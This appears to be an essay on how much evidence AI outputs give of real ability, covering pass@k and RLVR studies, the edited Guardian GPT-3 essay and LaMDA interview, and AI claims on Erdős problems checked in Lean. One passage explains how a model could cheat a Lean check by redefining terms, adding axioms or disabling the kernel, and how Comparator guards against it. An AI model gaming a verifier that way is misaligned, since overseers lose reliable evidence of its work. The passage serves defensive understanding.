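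Repeated success is better evidence, because a uniform guesser has less than one chance in a million of being right ten times in 1,024 attempts. But a guesser who has narrowed the answer to 100 candidates would be right about ten times on average, so even this result doesn't show that the model solved the problem.

### Whether training adds ability

These calculations bear on a dispute about how language models learn to reason. A developer first trains a base model to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model then attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes responses like the correct ones more likely. The resulting models do much better on a single attempt. This may be because they have gained new abilities, or only because they use the base model's existing abilities more often.

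Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving both kinds of model many attempts. In mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions trained by RLVR. They used six benchmarks, including AIME 2024, and allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024.

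The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves and watched the two measures move apart:

| Qwen2.5-7B on unseen Omni-MATH problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
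| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and that it often narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

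The crossing of the curves does not establish this on its own. An expert who always solves half of the AIME problems and never solves the rest would score 50% at every k. A uniform guesser would score 0.1% at k = 1 and overtake that expert at k = 693. The AIME totals do not settle the matter either. If they come from 1,024 attempts per problem, as the AIME curves do, a uniform guesser would solve 19 problems on average and 23 or more about 10% of the time.

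Yue and colleagues saw this difficulty and tried to remove problems that are easy to guess. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base model for answers without any working, and dropped a problem if the model was right at least once but in fewer than 5% of tries. In effect, this measures the chance baseline by experiment. The filter removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and the curves for the remaining 18 showed a similar trend.

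For the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%, they also read the reasoning in every response with a correct answer and looked for at least one sound derivation.

| Hardest solved problems | Base model: with a sound derivation | Trained model: with a sound derivation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after the filter | 5 of 6, and one unclear | 4 of 6 |
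| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

So the base model had usually found a real solution at least once, though the AIME figure is based on only six or seven problems. The base models also caught up on programming, which is stronger evidence against guessing because a program that passes all its tests is almost never a lucky guess.

It is hard to judge whether a derivation is sound, even by hand. Yue and colleagues print a base model's response to an AIME 2024 problem as an example of correct reasoning. The problem states how many residents of a town own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The model sets up a correct equation, then writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905. The two mistakes cancel when it subtracts, so it gets the right answer, 73, though either mistake alone would have given a fraction.

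### Counting only correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k is the wrong measure because it counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt succeeds only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c counts only attempts that meet both conditions.

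One of their examples concerns a regular octagon whose corners are each coloured red or blue at random. The problem asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The base model counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets total 106, so the model's final answer was correct although all three counts were wrong. The match may have been luck, or the model may have memorised the answer and fitted the counts to it.

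Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR, on five benchmarks. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@K, as before. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result deserves more weight because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

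There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each one three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for solutions with at least one, a majority or all three verdicts in favour. They checked some difficult cases themselves and acknowledged that the judge makes mistakes.

More attempts give a judge more chances to approve a bad solution, just as they give the model more chances to guess the answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 30 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of such solutions. The judge then has a 79% chance of approving at least one. Requiring three approvals of the same solution would reduce this to 0.4% if the verdicts were independent, but a judge that overlooks an error once will probably overlook it again.

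*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the method by separately inserting errors into the reasoning and the final answers of solutions. It used the original judge instructions and three verdicts per solution. Errors in the reasoning barely changed how often any judge approved. The average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k also fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 between two generations of the models that wrote the solutions.

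This weakens the reply to Yue and colleagues but doesn't refute it. If the judge had checked only answers, the two measures would have matched, so it must have rejected many of the base model's correct answers for some other reason. It may have found real errors, but its instructions also required it to fault missing steps, and a short solution can be correct without stating every step.

A correct answer after bad reasoning need not be a guess either. Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers also makes sound reasoning more common, provided sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested such training on a collection of puzzles and found that it generally did not make the answers depend more on the written reasoning. The training also generally did not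 make it easier for a separate model to recover the answer from that reasoning, and on 17 tasks this became harder. The models could solve many of the tasks without writing any reasoning, so the written reasoning may not show how a model got its answer.

### What experiments in 2026 added

Later experiments found that RLVR can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On the BoxNet puzzle, where the base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

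An average can hide gains of this kind. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable. More problems changed from solvable to unsolved, so overall pass@256 fell. When training used only problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

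*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that the choice and order of training problems also matter. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 13.3 points, while training with a curriculum raised it by 12.2. These results contradict any general claim that such training can't raise a model above its base. However, pass@256 checks only final answers, and AIME answers can be guessed. With 256 attempts per problem, guessing uniformly among all possible answers scores only 23%, but guessing among 100 candidates that include the correct answer scores 92%.

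Cheng and colleagues also looked for new methods of solution by comparing 16 responses from each model on each of 240 questions. They found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's responses to the same question. Some of these methods may not be new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 of its responses 44% of the time.

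Training can raise a model's score while changing little of its behaviour. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a base model with 4 billion parameters, whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after training. They then let the base model write the responses, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" raised it to 13.2%.

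A few better choices can still turn a practically impossible solution into a common one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* attributes the gains from RLVR to this effect. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to nine in ten, the model succeeds about 12% of the time, as calculated earlier for a twenty-step job. No single step is new, but the base model would almost never have produced the whole solution in 1,024 attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability again depends partly on what "can" means.

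### What a derivation adds to the answer

In all of these tests, how much evidence a single success provides depends on how much of the response someone has checked. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, and a fluent writer without the relevant skill would get each one right with probability 1/10, given that the earlier ones were right. A complete derivation would then have probability 10^-10 and provide 33 bits of evidence. Choosing the best of 1,024 attempts subtracts 10 bits, which leaves a chance of about one in ten million that luck would produce such a derivation. The final answer alone, picked from the same 1,024 attempts, provides no bits of evidence.

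The 1/10 figure is invented, and it is much too low for routine algebra, since a fluent model gets most routine steps right. Only steps that require an idea should count. If five of the ten are routine, the derivation provides 17 bits of evidence, and the chance of a lucky success among 1,024 attempts rises to about 1%. A derivation with only two or three difficult steps may therefore be produced by luck in a thousand attempts, while a long research proof has far too many difficult steps for luck to explain it.

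## Texts edited by people: the Guardian's GPT-3 essay and the LaMDA interview

The calculations so far assume that the published text is exactly what the model wrote. If somebody edited it, its best features may be the editor's work, and the number of attempts no longer limits how much a person contributed. People edited both an essay by GPT-3 in 2020 and an interview with LaMDA, a dialogue system built at Google, in 2022. Later models write far better, but both cases are still useful because the editors described what they did.

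### How the Guardian made its essay

On 8 September 2020, the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3 generated the text, in which a robot narrator argues that people have no reason to fear AI. Within days, readers had shared the piece more than 46,000 times.

Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, commissioned the essay and worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student experienced with GPT-3. Hinton and Wagemans's study of the essay, *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, includes the full prompt, which Porr and Guardian staff wrote. The prompt is about 110 words long and opens in the voice of a robot: "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence." The robot then mentions Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and promises to convince readers not to worry. The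 rest of the prompt asks for a simple and concise op-ed of around 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. It also supplies an argument, that self-driving cars will make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people. People had therefore chosen the speaker, the conclusion, the opponent and one of the reasons before GPT-3 wrote anything, and some of their text ended up in the published essay.

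*Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that Porr generated eight articles because the quality of GPT-3's output varied, and that Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. In a note under the essay, quoted by the website Mind Matters (2020), the editors said they had picked the best parts of each output to capture GPT-3's different styles, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in some places. They added that they could have run one of the outputs whole, and that the essay took less time to edit than many human op-eds.

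Critics objected that nobody could check this. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) argued that, without the original outputs, readers could not tell whether GPT-3 or the editors were mainly responsible for the essay. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said he would have liked to see the eight essays, and that splicing them misinformed anyone who didn't read the small print. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and crediting the spammers with Hamlet. His comparison overstates what splicing can do, since cutting and pasting can't produce a line that is missing from the source texts. Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, thought the essay was a reasonable piece of journalism, but he would also have liked to see the raw material.

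Fontanella-Khan replied that printing one output would have been fine but would have left out other interesting things GPT-3 had written, and that printing all eight seemed too much. The Guardian had pulled out GPT-3's best arguments, as an editor would for any other contributor. She told Tobitt that the result was "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be".

This is a good defence of the essay as journalism. Newspapers edit columnists heavily, and readers don't mind, because nobody doubts that a columnist can write a coherent essay. But people wanted to know whether GPT-3 could. The published piece also can't represent GPT-3's best outputs, because GPT-3 never produced it in a single run.

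The Guardian published a follow-up article the next day and printed one of the outputs in full. Hinton and Wagemans judged that this output could not have passed as a normal opinion piece. Citing the follow-up, they also report that some outputs ignored the word limit or contained random lists from the internet. They considered the claims in the editors' note somewhat exaggerated, though the one printed output doesn't rule out that another of the eight was good enough to run.

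### What the splicing could have added

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the eight outputs had ten paragraphs. An editor who prints the best output whole adds at most 3 bits. An editor who instead picks eight of the 80 paragraphs and puts them in any order can make

80 × 79 × 78 × ... × 73 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15

different essays, so the choice among them adds up to 50 bits. About 35 of these come from choosing the paragraphs and 15 from ordering them.

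Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries about one bit per character. A 500-word essay has around 3,000 characters, so it contains about 3,000 bits, and splicing accounts for less than 2% of them. The published essay was about twice as long, with 17 paragraphs. Choosing and ordering 17 of 80 paragraphs can add 105 bits, so the editor's share stays about the same. By this measure, nearly all of the essay came from GPT-3 and its prompt.

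But some bits matter more than others. Most of the 3,000 come from the choice of words within sentences, and few people who had used GPT-3 doubted that it could write good sentences. The essay looked impressive because its paragraphs seemed to follow a plan. Even if only one order of the eight paragraphs made sense, picking it out would take only log2 8!, or about 15 bits, and the editors could have supplied all 15 by reordering the paragraphs. If one in a million of the possible arrangements read like a planned essay, the editors would still have about a billion to choose from.

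A competent editor with 80 fluent paragraphs on the same theme could produce a coherent essay whether or not the model could plan one. RMIT, an Australian university, wrote that readers might be astonished at how coherent and stylistically consistent the Guardian essay was. Mind Matters replied sceptically that the essay's most impressive part was its coherent narrative, which the editors had created.

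OpenAI's own paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had described this weakness a few months earlier. GPT-3's samples sometimes repeated themselves, contradicted themselves, and lost coherence over long passages. But it could also write short news articles that were hard to recognise as machine-written. The hardest to recognise was a report on a split in the Methodist Church, for which only 12% of people's judgments were correct. OpenAI printed it beside the easiest to recognise, at 61%, and promised to release 500 unselected samples. The paper had therefore already provided better evidence than the Guardian essay that GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs.

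The essay's individual arguments are a fairer test of GPT-3 than the essay's structure. Hinton and Wagemans treated the text as GPT-3's own work because each argument stood in its own paragraph and did not depend on the rest. They found an argument in nine of the 17 paragraphs. Two of these were arguments against the essay's main claim, and two repeated others. Of the remaining five, they accepted only one, that the robot is a servant of humans because it does only what humans program it to do. Another, that people should not worry because they have nothing to fear, was circular. A third relied on the authority of an unnamed American reader. In a paragraph about rights for robots, GPT-3 wrote "us" as if it were human.

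These faults survived even though the editors had eight outputs to choose from, which suggests that good arguments were rare in them. This is weak evidence, though, because Fontanella-Khan was looking for interesting passages and may have passed over sounder but duller ones. The editors also left in contradictions that they could have removed by cutting the paragraphs that argued for the other side, so the splicing probably contributed much less to the essay than it could have.

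### Bits from choosing and bits from the prompt

Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* counts all such contributions to one of his illustrations, which contained fewer than 65 bits of his own choices. Besides the rounds of selection, he allowed up to 20 bits for the text prompt, 13 for the ratings that had adapted the image generator to his taste and 9 for a style he had borrowed. Repainting part of the image and choosing how to enlarge it added about 3 more. A careless illustration, made from a prompt of one to three words, gets fewer than 10 bits. Gwern estimated that his image had taken perhaps 100 times as much effort as a careless one and contained six times as much information.

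It took so much effort partly because he had to reject many images that were malformed or missed the point. He considered the 25 or so bits from selecting, repainting and enlarging wasted, because a better image generator would have made much of that work unnecessary. That is true if the goal is a good picture, but those choices matter most for judging the generator, because they remove the evidence of its weaknesses. The Guardian's editors also removed such evidence when they cut irrelevant passages from GPT-3's outputs.

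The prompt may have contributed more to the essay than the splicing did. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define the human share of a text y, written by a model from a person's input x, as

φ = I(x; y) / I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) - I(y | x).

Here I(y) is -log p(y) for the model without the person's input, and I(y | x) is the same quantity with it. If the input makes the text much more probable, the person's share is large. Xie and colleagues tried this on news articles, poems, and the abstracts of papers and patents. The share was highest when the model polished a finished human text, lower when it wrote from a summary, and lowest when it had only a title. They also showed people 1,500 pairs of texts whose measured shares differed by more than 0.1, and asked which text in each pair contained more human contribution. The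 answers matched the measure for 96% of the pairs.

The Guardian's prompt has about 600 characters, or about 600 bits on Shannon's estimate. It can have contributed at most that much to any one output, which is twelve times what the splicing could add in the example above. Its actual contribution was probably smaller, because GPT-3 often strayed from its instructions. GPT-3 deserves no credit for choosing to reassure people about AI or for thinking to answer Hawking, because the prompt supplied both ideas.

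### How Lemoine edited the LaMDA interview

In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published an interview in which LaMDA claimed to be a person with feelings. He urged people to take seriously the possibility that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had experiences such as pleasure or fear. Google officially rejected the idea and put him on paid leave, as ZDNet's *Sentient?* reported.

Lemoine (2022) wrote in a note at the top of the public version of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one. He said they had edited their own prompts where needed for readability, but never LaMDA's responses.

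The version that Lemoine wrote for colleagues at Google explains the editing more fully. Lemoine held four of the conversations on 28 March 2022, and his collaborator held the other five on 30 March. They cut the text to a length that people might enjoy reading in one sitting, and sometimes changed the order of the exchanges. They marked the 18 prompts they had reworded. They kept LaMDA's responses verbatim, but where it had continued after a prompt such as "go on", they sometimes joined the pieces into a single answer. Lemoine also linked to the full conversations so that others could compare them with the edited version, something the Guardian never did for its eight essays.

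Editing the questions in an interview can change what the answers mean, even if the answers are left alone. Early in the interview, Lemoine says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and says it wants everyone to understand that it is a person. Lemoine marked this question as edited, so someone who has only the interview can't tell what he originally asked.

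Changing the order also matters because each reply depends on the text before it in the session. LaMDA's statement that it has a deep fear of being turned off may have followed a few neutral remarks or a long discussion of fear and death, and the edited interview doesn't show which.

Joining the conversations also makes LaMDA seem more consistent than it may have been. Lemoine told his colleagues that LaMDA speaks through personas, and that some of their properties vary from one conversation to another. He said that he and his collaborator had struggled with this when they made one interview out of nine conversations. The two of them selected and arranged the replies that make LaMDA's character seem steady, which a reader may take as a sign of a stable self. As with the Guardian essay, most of the coherence came from the editing.

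The interview does support more modest claims about LaMDA. When asked for a fable with animals about its own life, LaMDA wrote one in which a wise old owl protects a forest from a monster with human skin. It said the owl represented itself and the monster represented life's difficulties. It also gave a sensible reading of a Zen saying about a broken mirror. These replies are good evidence that LaMDA could hold a fluent conversation about a story or a metaphor. The fable is weaker evidence that it could write a story of that length in a single response, because Lemoine did not mark where he had joined responses.

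### Why unedited answers would not have shown sentience

Even the complete, unedited conversations could not have established that LaMDA was sentient, because there is no agreed procedure for determining from a dialogue whether the speaker has experiences. Lemoine accepted this. Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) quotes him as saying that there was no scientific evidence either way "because no accepted scientific definition of 'sentience' exists". He later wrote that his opinion about LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why 'Is LaMDA Sentient?' Is an Empty Question*.

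The same problem came up in the interview itself. When the collaborator told LaMDA that there was no conclusive test, LaMDA suggested that people liking it would be a good indicator. The collaborator pointed out that people also like inanimate objects.

Without a checker, one can still ask how much more likely the answers would be from a sentient system than from one without experiences. The evidence in an answer is

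log2 [P(answer | sentient) / P(answer | not sentient)] bits.

The right baseline for the second probability is a language model that has no experiences but has learned from a great deal of human conversation. People often write that they have feelings and are afraid of death, and such a model will write the same when the conversation calls for it. Suppose it would agree that it is sentient 90% of the time (an invented figure) when someone asks as Lemoine did, and that a sentient system would always agree. The answer then provides only 0.15 bits of evidence for sentience. More answers of the same kind add little, because a model that has taken the role of a sentient machine tends to keep to it.

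Lemoine's questions made such answers likely. He asked LaMDA what they could talk about to show off its version of sentience, and what about its use of language made it sentient when other systems were not. He told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. Later he proposed assuming that some of its feelings were the same as human ones. The newsletter Last Week in AI cited this prompting, LaMDA's size and its conversational training data as reasons it could give these answers without being sentient.

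Lemoine also asked sceptically whether he might be projecting, and how he could tell that LaMDA really felt what it described. LaMDA answered that inspecting its code would reveal variables that track its emotions. Lemoine, who knew that LaMDA was a neural network with billions of numerical weights, replied that it was not that easy. A better control, which the interview does not include, would have been to tell LaMDA in a fresh session that people wanted to know why it was not sentient. If it had agreed just as readily, its first answer would have been worthless as evidence. If it had refused, that would have been some evidence of a settled disposition to claim sentience, but a model can acquire that disposition from training without having any experiences.

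Some of LaMDA's statements about itself were false, such as that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. When Lemoine remarked that it had often described doing things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise. It described its feelings in the same manner, and those claims are hard to trust because nobody can check them.

None of this proves that LaMDA lacked experiences. A Google researcher once asked it how he could be sure that it was not a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. According to the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, LaMDA replied, "You'll just have to take my word for it", and added that the researcher couldn't prove he wasn't a zombie either. That is true, but people have other reasons to believe that other people are conscious, such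 as their similar brains and shared evolutionary history, while for LaMDA there was little evidence except its words.

### How much each kind of editing can add

A text reveals more about the model when its editor is allowed to change less. The table applies this to the earlier 500-word essay and gives upper limits, assuming eight outputs, each with ten paragraphs of four sentences.

| What the editor does | Most it can add | What the result still shows |
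|---|---|---|
| Selecting: prints one of eight outputs whole | 3 bits | The model wrote the whole text in one run |
| Trimming: deletes any of the 40 sentences in one output | 40 bits | The model wrote every sentence, in this order |
| Splicing: joins eight of 80 paragraphs in any order | 50 bits | The model wrote every paragraph, though perhaps for another place |
| Correcting: replaces single words | about 25 bits per word | The model wrote most of the text |
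| Rewriting: changes anything | about 3,000 bits | Nothing certain without the original |

Correcting one word can add at most about 25 bits, 9 for choosing which of 500 words to replace and 16 for choosing the new word from a vocabulary of 50,000. Two such replacements can add almost as much as all the splicing. Most real corrections add far less because they are easy to predict. If GPT-3 writes "teh", changing it to "the" adds practically nothing.

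The amounts also depend on how finely the editor works. Someone who splices sentences instead of paragraphs, and picks 32 of the 320 in any order, can add about 264 bits. Deleting individual words can add up to one bit for each word in the original, or 500 bits for this essay, and removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. An editor who says they "only made cuts" may therefore have changed a good deal.

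How much an edit matters also depends on the claim in dispute. Correcting a single minus sign in a calculation may turn a wrong answer into a right one, so even a tiny edit can destroy the evidence that the model solved the problem. But if a proof was already correct, a mathematician may reword most of it without affecting whether the model found it. Where a checker exists, running it on the model's unedited output separates the two cases.

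## Erdős problems: answers already in print and statements formalised wrongly

A correct proof can still mislead people about what a model can do. Somebody may have published it decades earlier, or it may answer an easier question than the one people cared about. Both happened in late 2025 with the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before he died in 1996.

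The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős problems on a website and marks each one as open or solved. The site listed 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, 652 of them open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By then, AI companies and hobbyists had been using the list for about a year to show what their models could do.

### Ten solutions that were already in print

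In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then made a stronger claim. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reproduces his post, which began, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that all had been open for decades.

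Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his website means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." GPT-5 had found papers with solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Weil later deleted the post.

The columnist Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. Bloom was milder, crediting GPT-5 with finding references, and it was Weil who described them as new solutions.

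Luck doesn't explain ten correct references. Suppose an unskilled searcher picked one paper at random from a million for each problem. Ten correct picks would be worth about 199 bits. Even if these were the only successes among 700 open problems, reporting only the successes could account for at most 73 of those bits. The skill GPT-5 clearly showed was searching the literature, which mathematicians value. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Igor Pak of UCLA called ChatGPT "fantastic in finding the right references", including connections that Google Scholar misses.

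Others soon made the same mistake as Weil. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price gave batches of problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, no language model had fully solved an open Erdős problem by itself before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that this was the second time he had been fooled in this way. Ten days later, he and Price got a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one.

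### Why more bits do not rule out memory

Contamination means that the answer was in the training data or in material the model could look up. The bits that rule out luck don't rule out contamination, because a long proof is much harder to guess but not much harder to copy. Repeating the run doesn't rule it out either. A model that succeeds ten times out of ten almost certainly wasn't lucky, but it may have recited the same stored proof each time.

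Readers therefore have to estimate the chance of contamination from what they know about the problem and the run. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its model Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so nine of its 13 answers (69%) were already in print. At that time, someone who knew only that an AI had correctly answered another listed problem should have thought the answer more likely to be old than new.

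A model can't have memorised a solution that first appeared after its training cut-off, the date after which no new text entered its training data. This is the best evidence against memory, but people can easily misdate the first solution, as Problem 333 shows. Switching off internet search prevents the model from looking up an answer during the run, but the model may still have seen the 1977 paper in training.

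A proof unlike the published one is also evidence against copying, although the model could still have taken its argument from another paper. A proof that matches the published one doesn't show that the model copied it, since people often find the same argument independently.

First Proof, a test for AI models, avoided most of these difficulties by using problems its organisers had already solved in their own research, with short proofs they had never published. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Such problems are few, however, and expert referees had to read every solution.

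Models can also rely on memory to different degrees. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a spectrum, following a lecture by Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can count as real research. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, produced with its model GPT-6 Astra, may include cases in between. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. A reader who thinks the model invented those ideas will overrate its ability, even though using them isn't the same as copying a solution.

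### What Lean certifies

Barreto had used another AI system to certify the proof of Problem 728 in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems by fixed rules, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

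A small difference between a formal statement and the original problem can change the question. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 - 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this when formalising a conjecture about differences may write a statement that is trivially true or plainly false. Lean's kernel will accept a correct proof of that statement because it doesn't check whether the statement matches the original problem. Someone who knows the problem has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

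If the model supplies the whole file, it can also cheat. It can redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, add the conjecture as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator keeps its own copy of the statement and accepts a submission only if

- the statement, and everything it depends on, is identical to that copy;
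- the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three;
- the whole proof passes when the kernel checks it again from the beginning.

One then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in. Epoch AI says Lean surely contains bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

None of this bears on contamination. Lean would have certified Erdős's own solution of Problem 333 as readily as a new one.

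### Problem 124: a correct proof of an easier question

At the end of November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, had proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean on its own. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on a forum for Lean users, whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, another user, replied that before everyone went crazy, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct.

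The problem starts with several different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d - 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each d supplies the powers d^k, d^(k+1), d^(k+2) and so on. Is every sufficiently large integer a sum of these powers, with each power used at most once?

A copy of the problem's page on the website primereboot gives two versions of this question. In the first, k is 0, so every d also contributes the number 1. In the second, k is any whole number from 1 up, and the numbers d must have no common factor. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li conjectured the second version and proved it for 3, 4 and 7. Erdős asked the first separately, though the page mentions some ambiguity about his question. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, an entry in a library of conjectures written in Lean, also lists the two versions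 separately. It credits the mathematician Boris Alexeev, using Aristotle, with solving the k = 0 version.

That version follows in a few lines from a known result called Brown's criterion. Suppose a list of whole numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. Then every positive integer is a sum of entries, with each entry used at most once. To apply this, put the powers of all the numbers d into one list and pick any entry x. For each d, let d^m be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

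1 + d + ... + d^(m-1) = (d^m - 1)/(d - 1) ≥ (x - 1)/(d - 1).

The fractions 1/(d - 1) add up to at least 1, so the entries smaller than x add up to at least x - 1. The criterion therefore holds for every x.

This argument fails without the 1s. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, it guarantees only that the smaller entries add up to at least x - 4, but the criterion requires at least x - 1.

Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but had left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and that without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed until Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, which found and formalised a solution within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* gives both Tao's explanation and a comment by Alexeev, who believed that the formal statement was faithful to the website's wording, or even slightly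 stronger. Lean can't detect an error in the original wording or in its translation. If Alexeev was right, the translation was accurate and the error was in the website's wording.

Aristotle did prove a statement that nobody had noticed was easy to prove. The proof still shows that an AI system can find a short proof from a known criterion without help, which is much less than the first reports suggested.

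### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

A mismatch can also occur in the middle of a proof. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the problem. The proof is meant to show that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, even if the motion starts out smooth. OpenAI released a 166-page paper with a Lean version.

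*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and reports that, for one estimate in Lemma 8.6, the Lean code proves a weaker statement. The theorem is still true if its final statement in Lean is the right one and the kernel accepts the proof. In that case, the weaker estimate was enough wherever the Lean proof used it. But the Lean proof doesn't cover the stronger estimate in the written proof, which could still be wrong.

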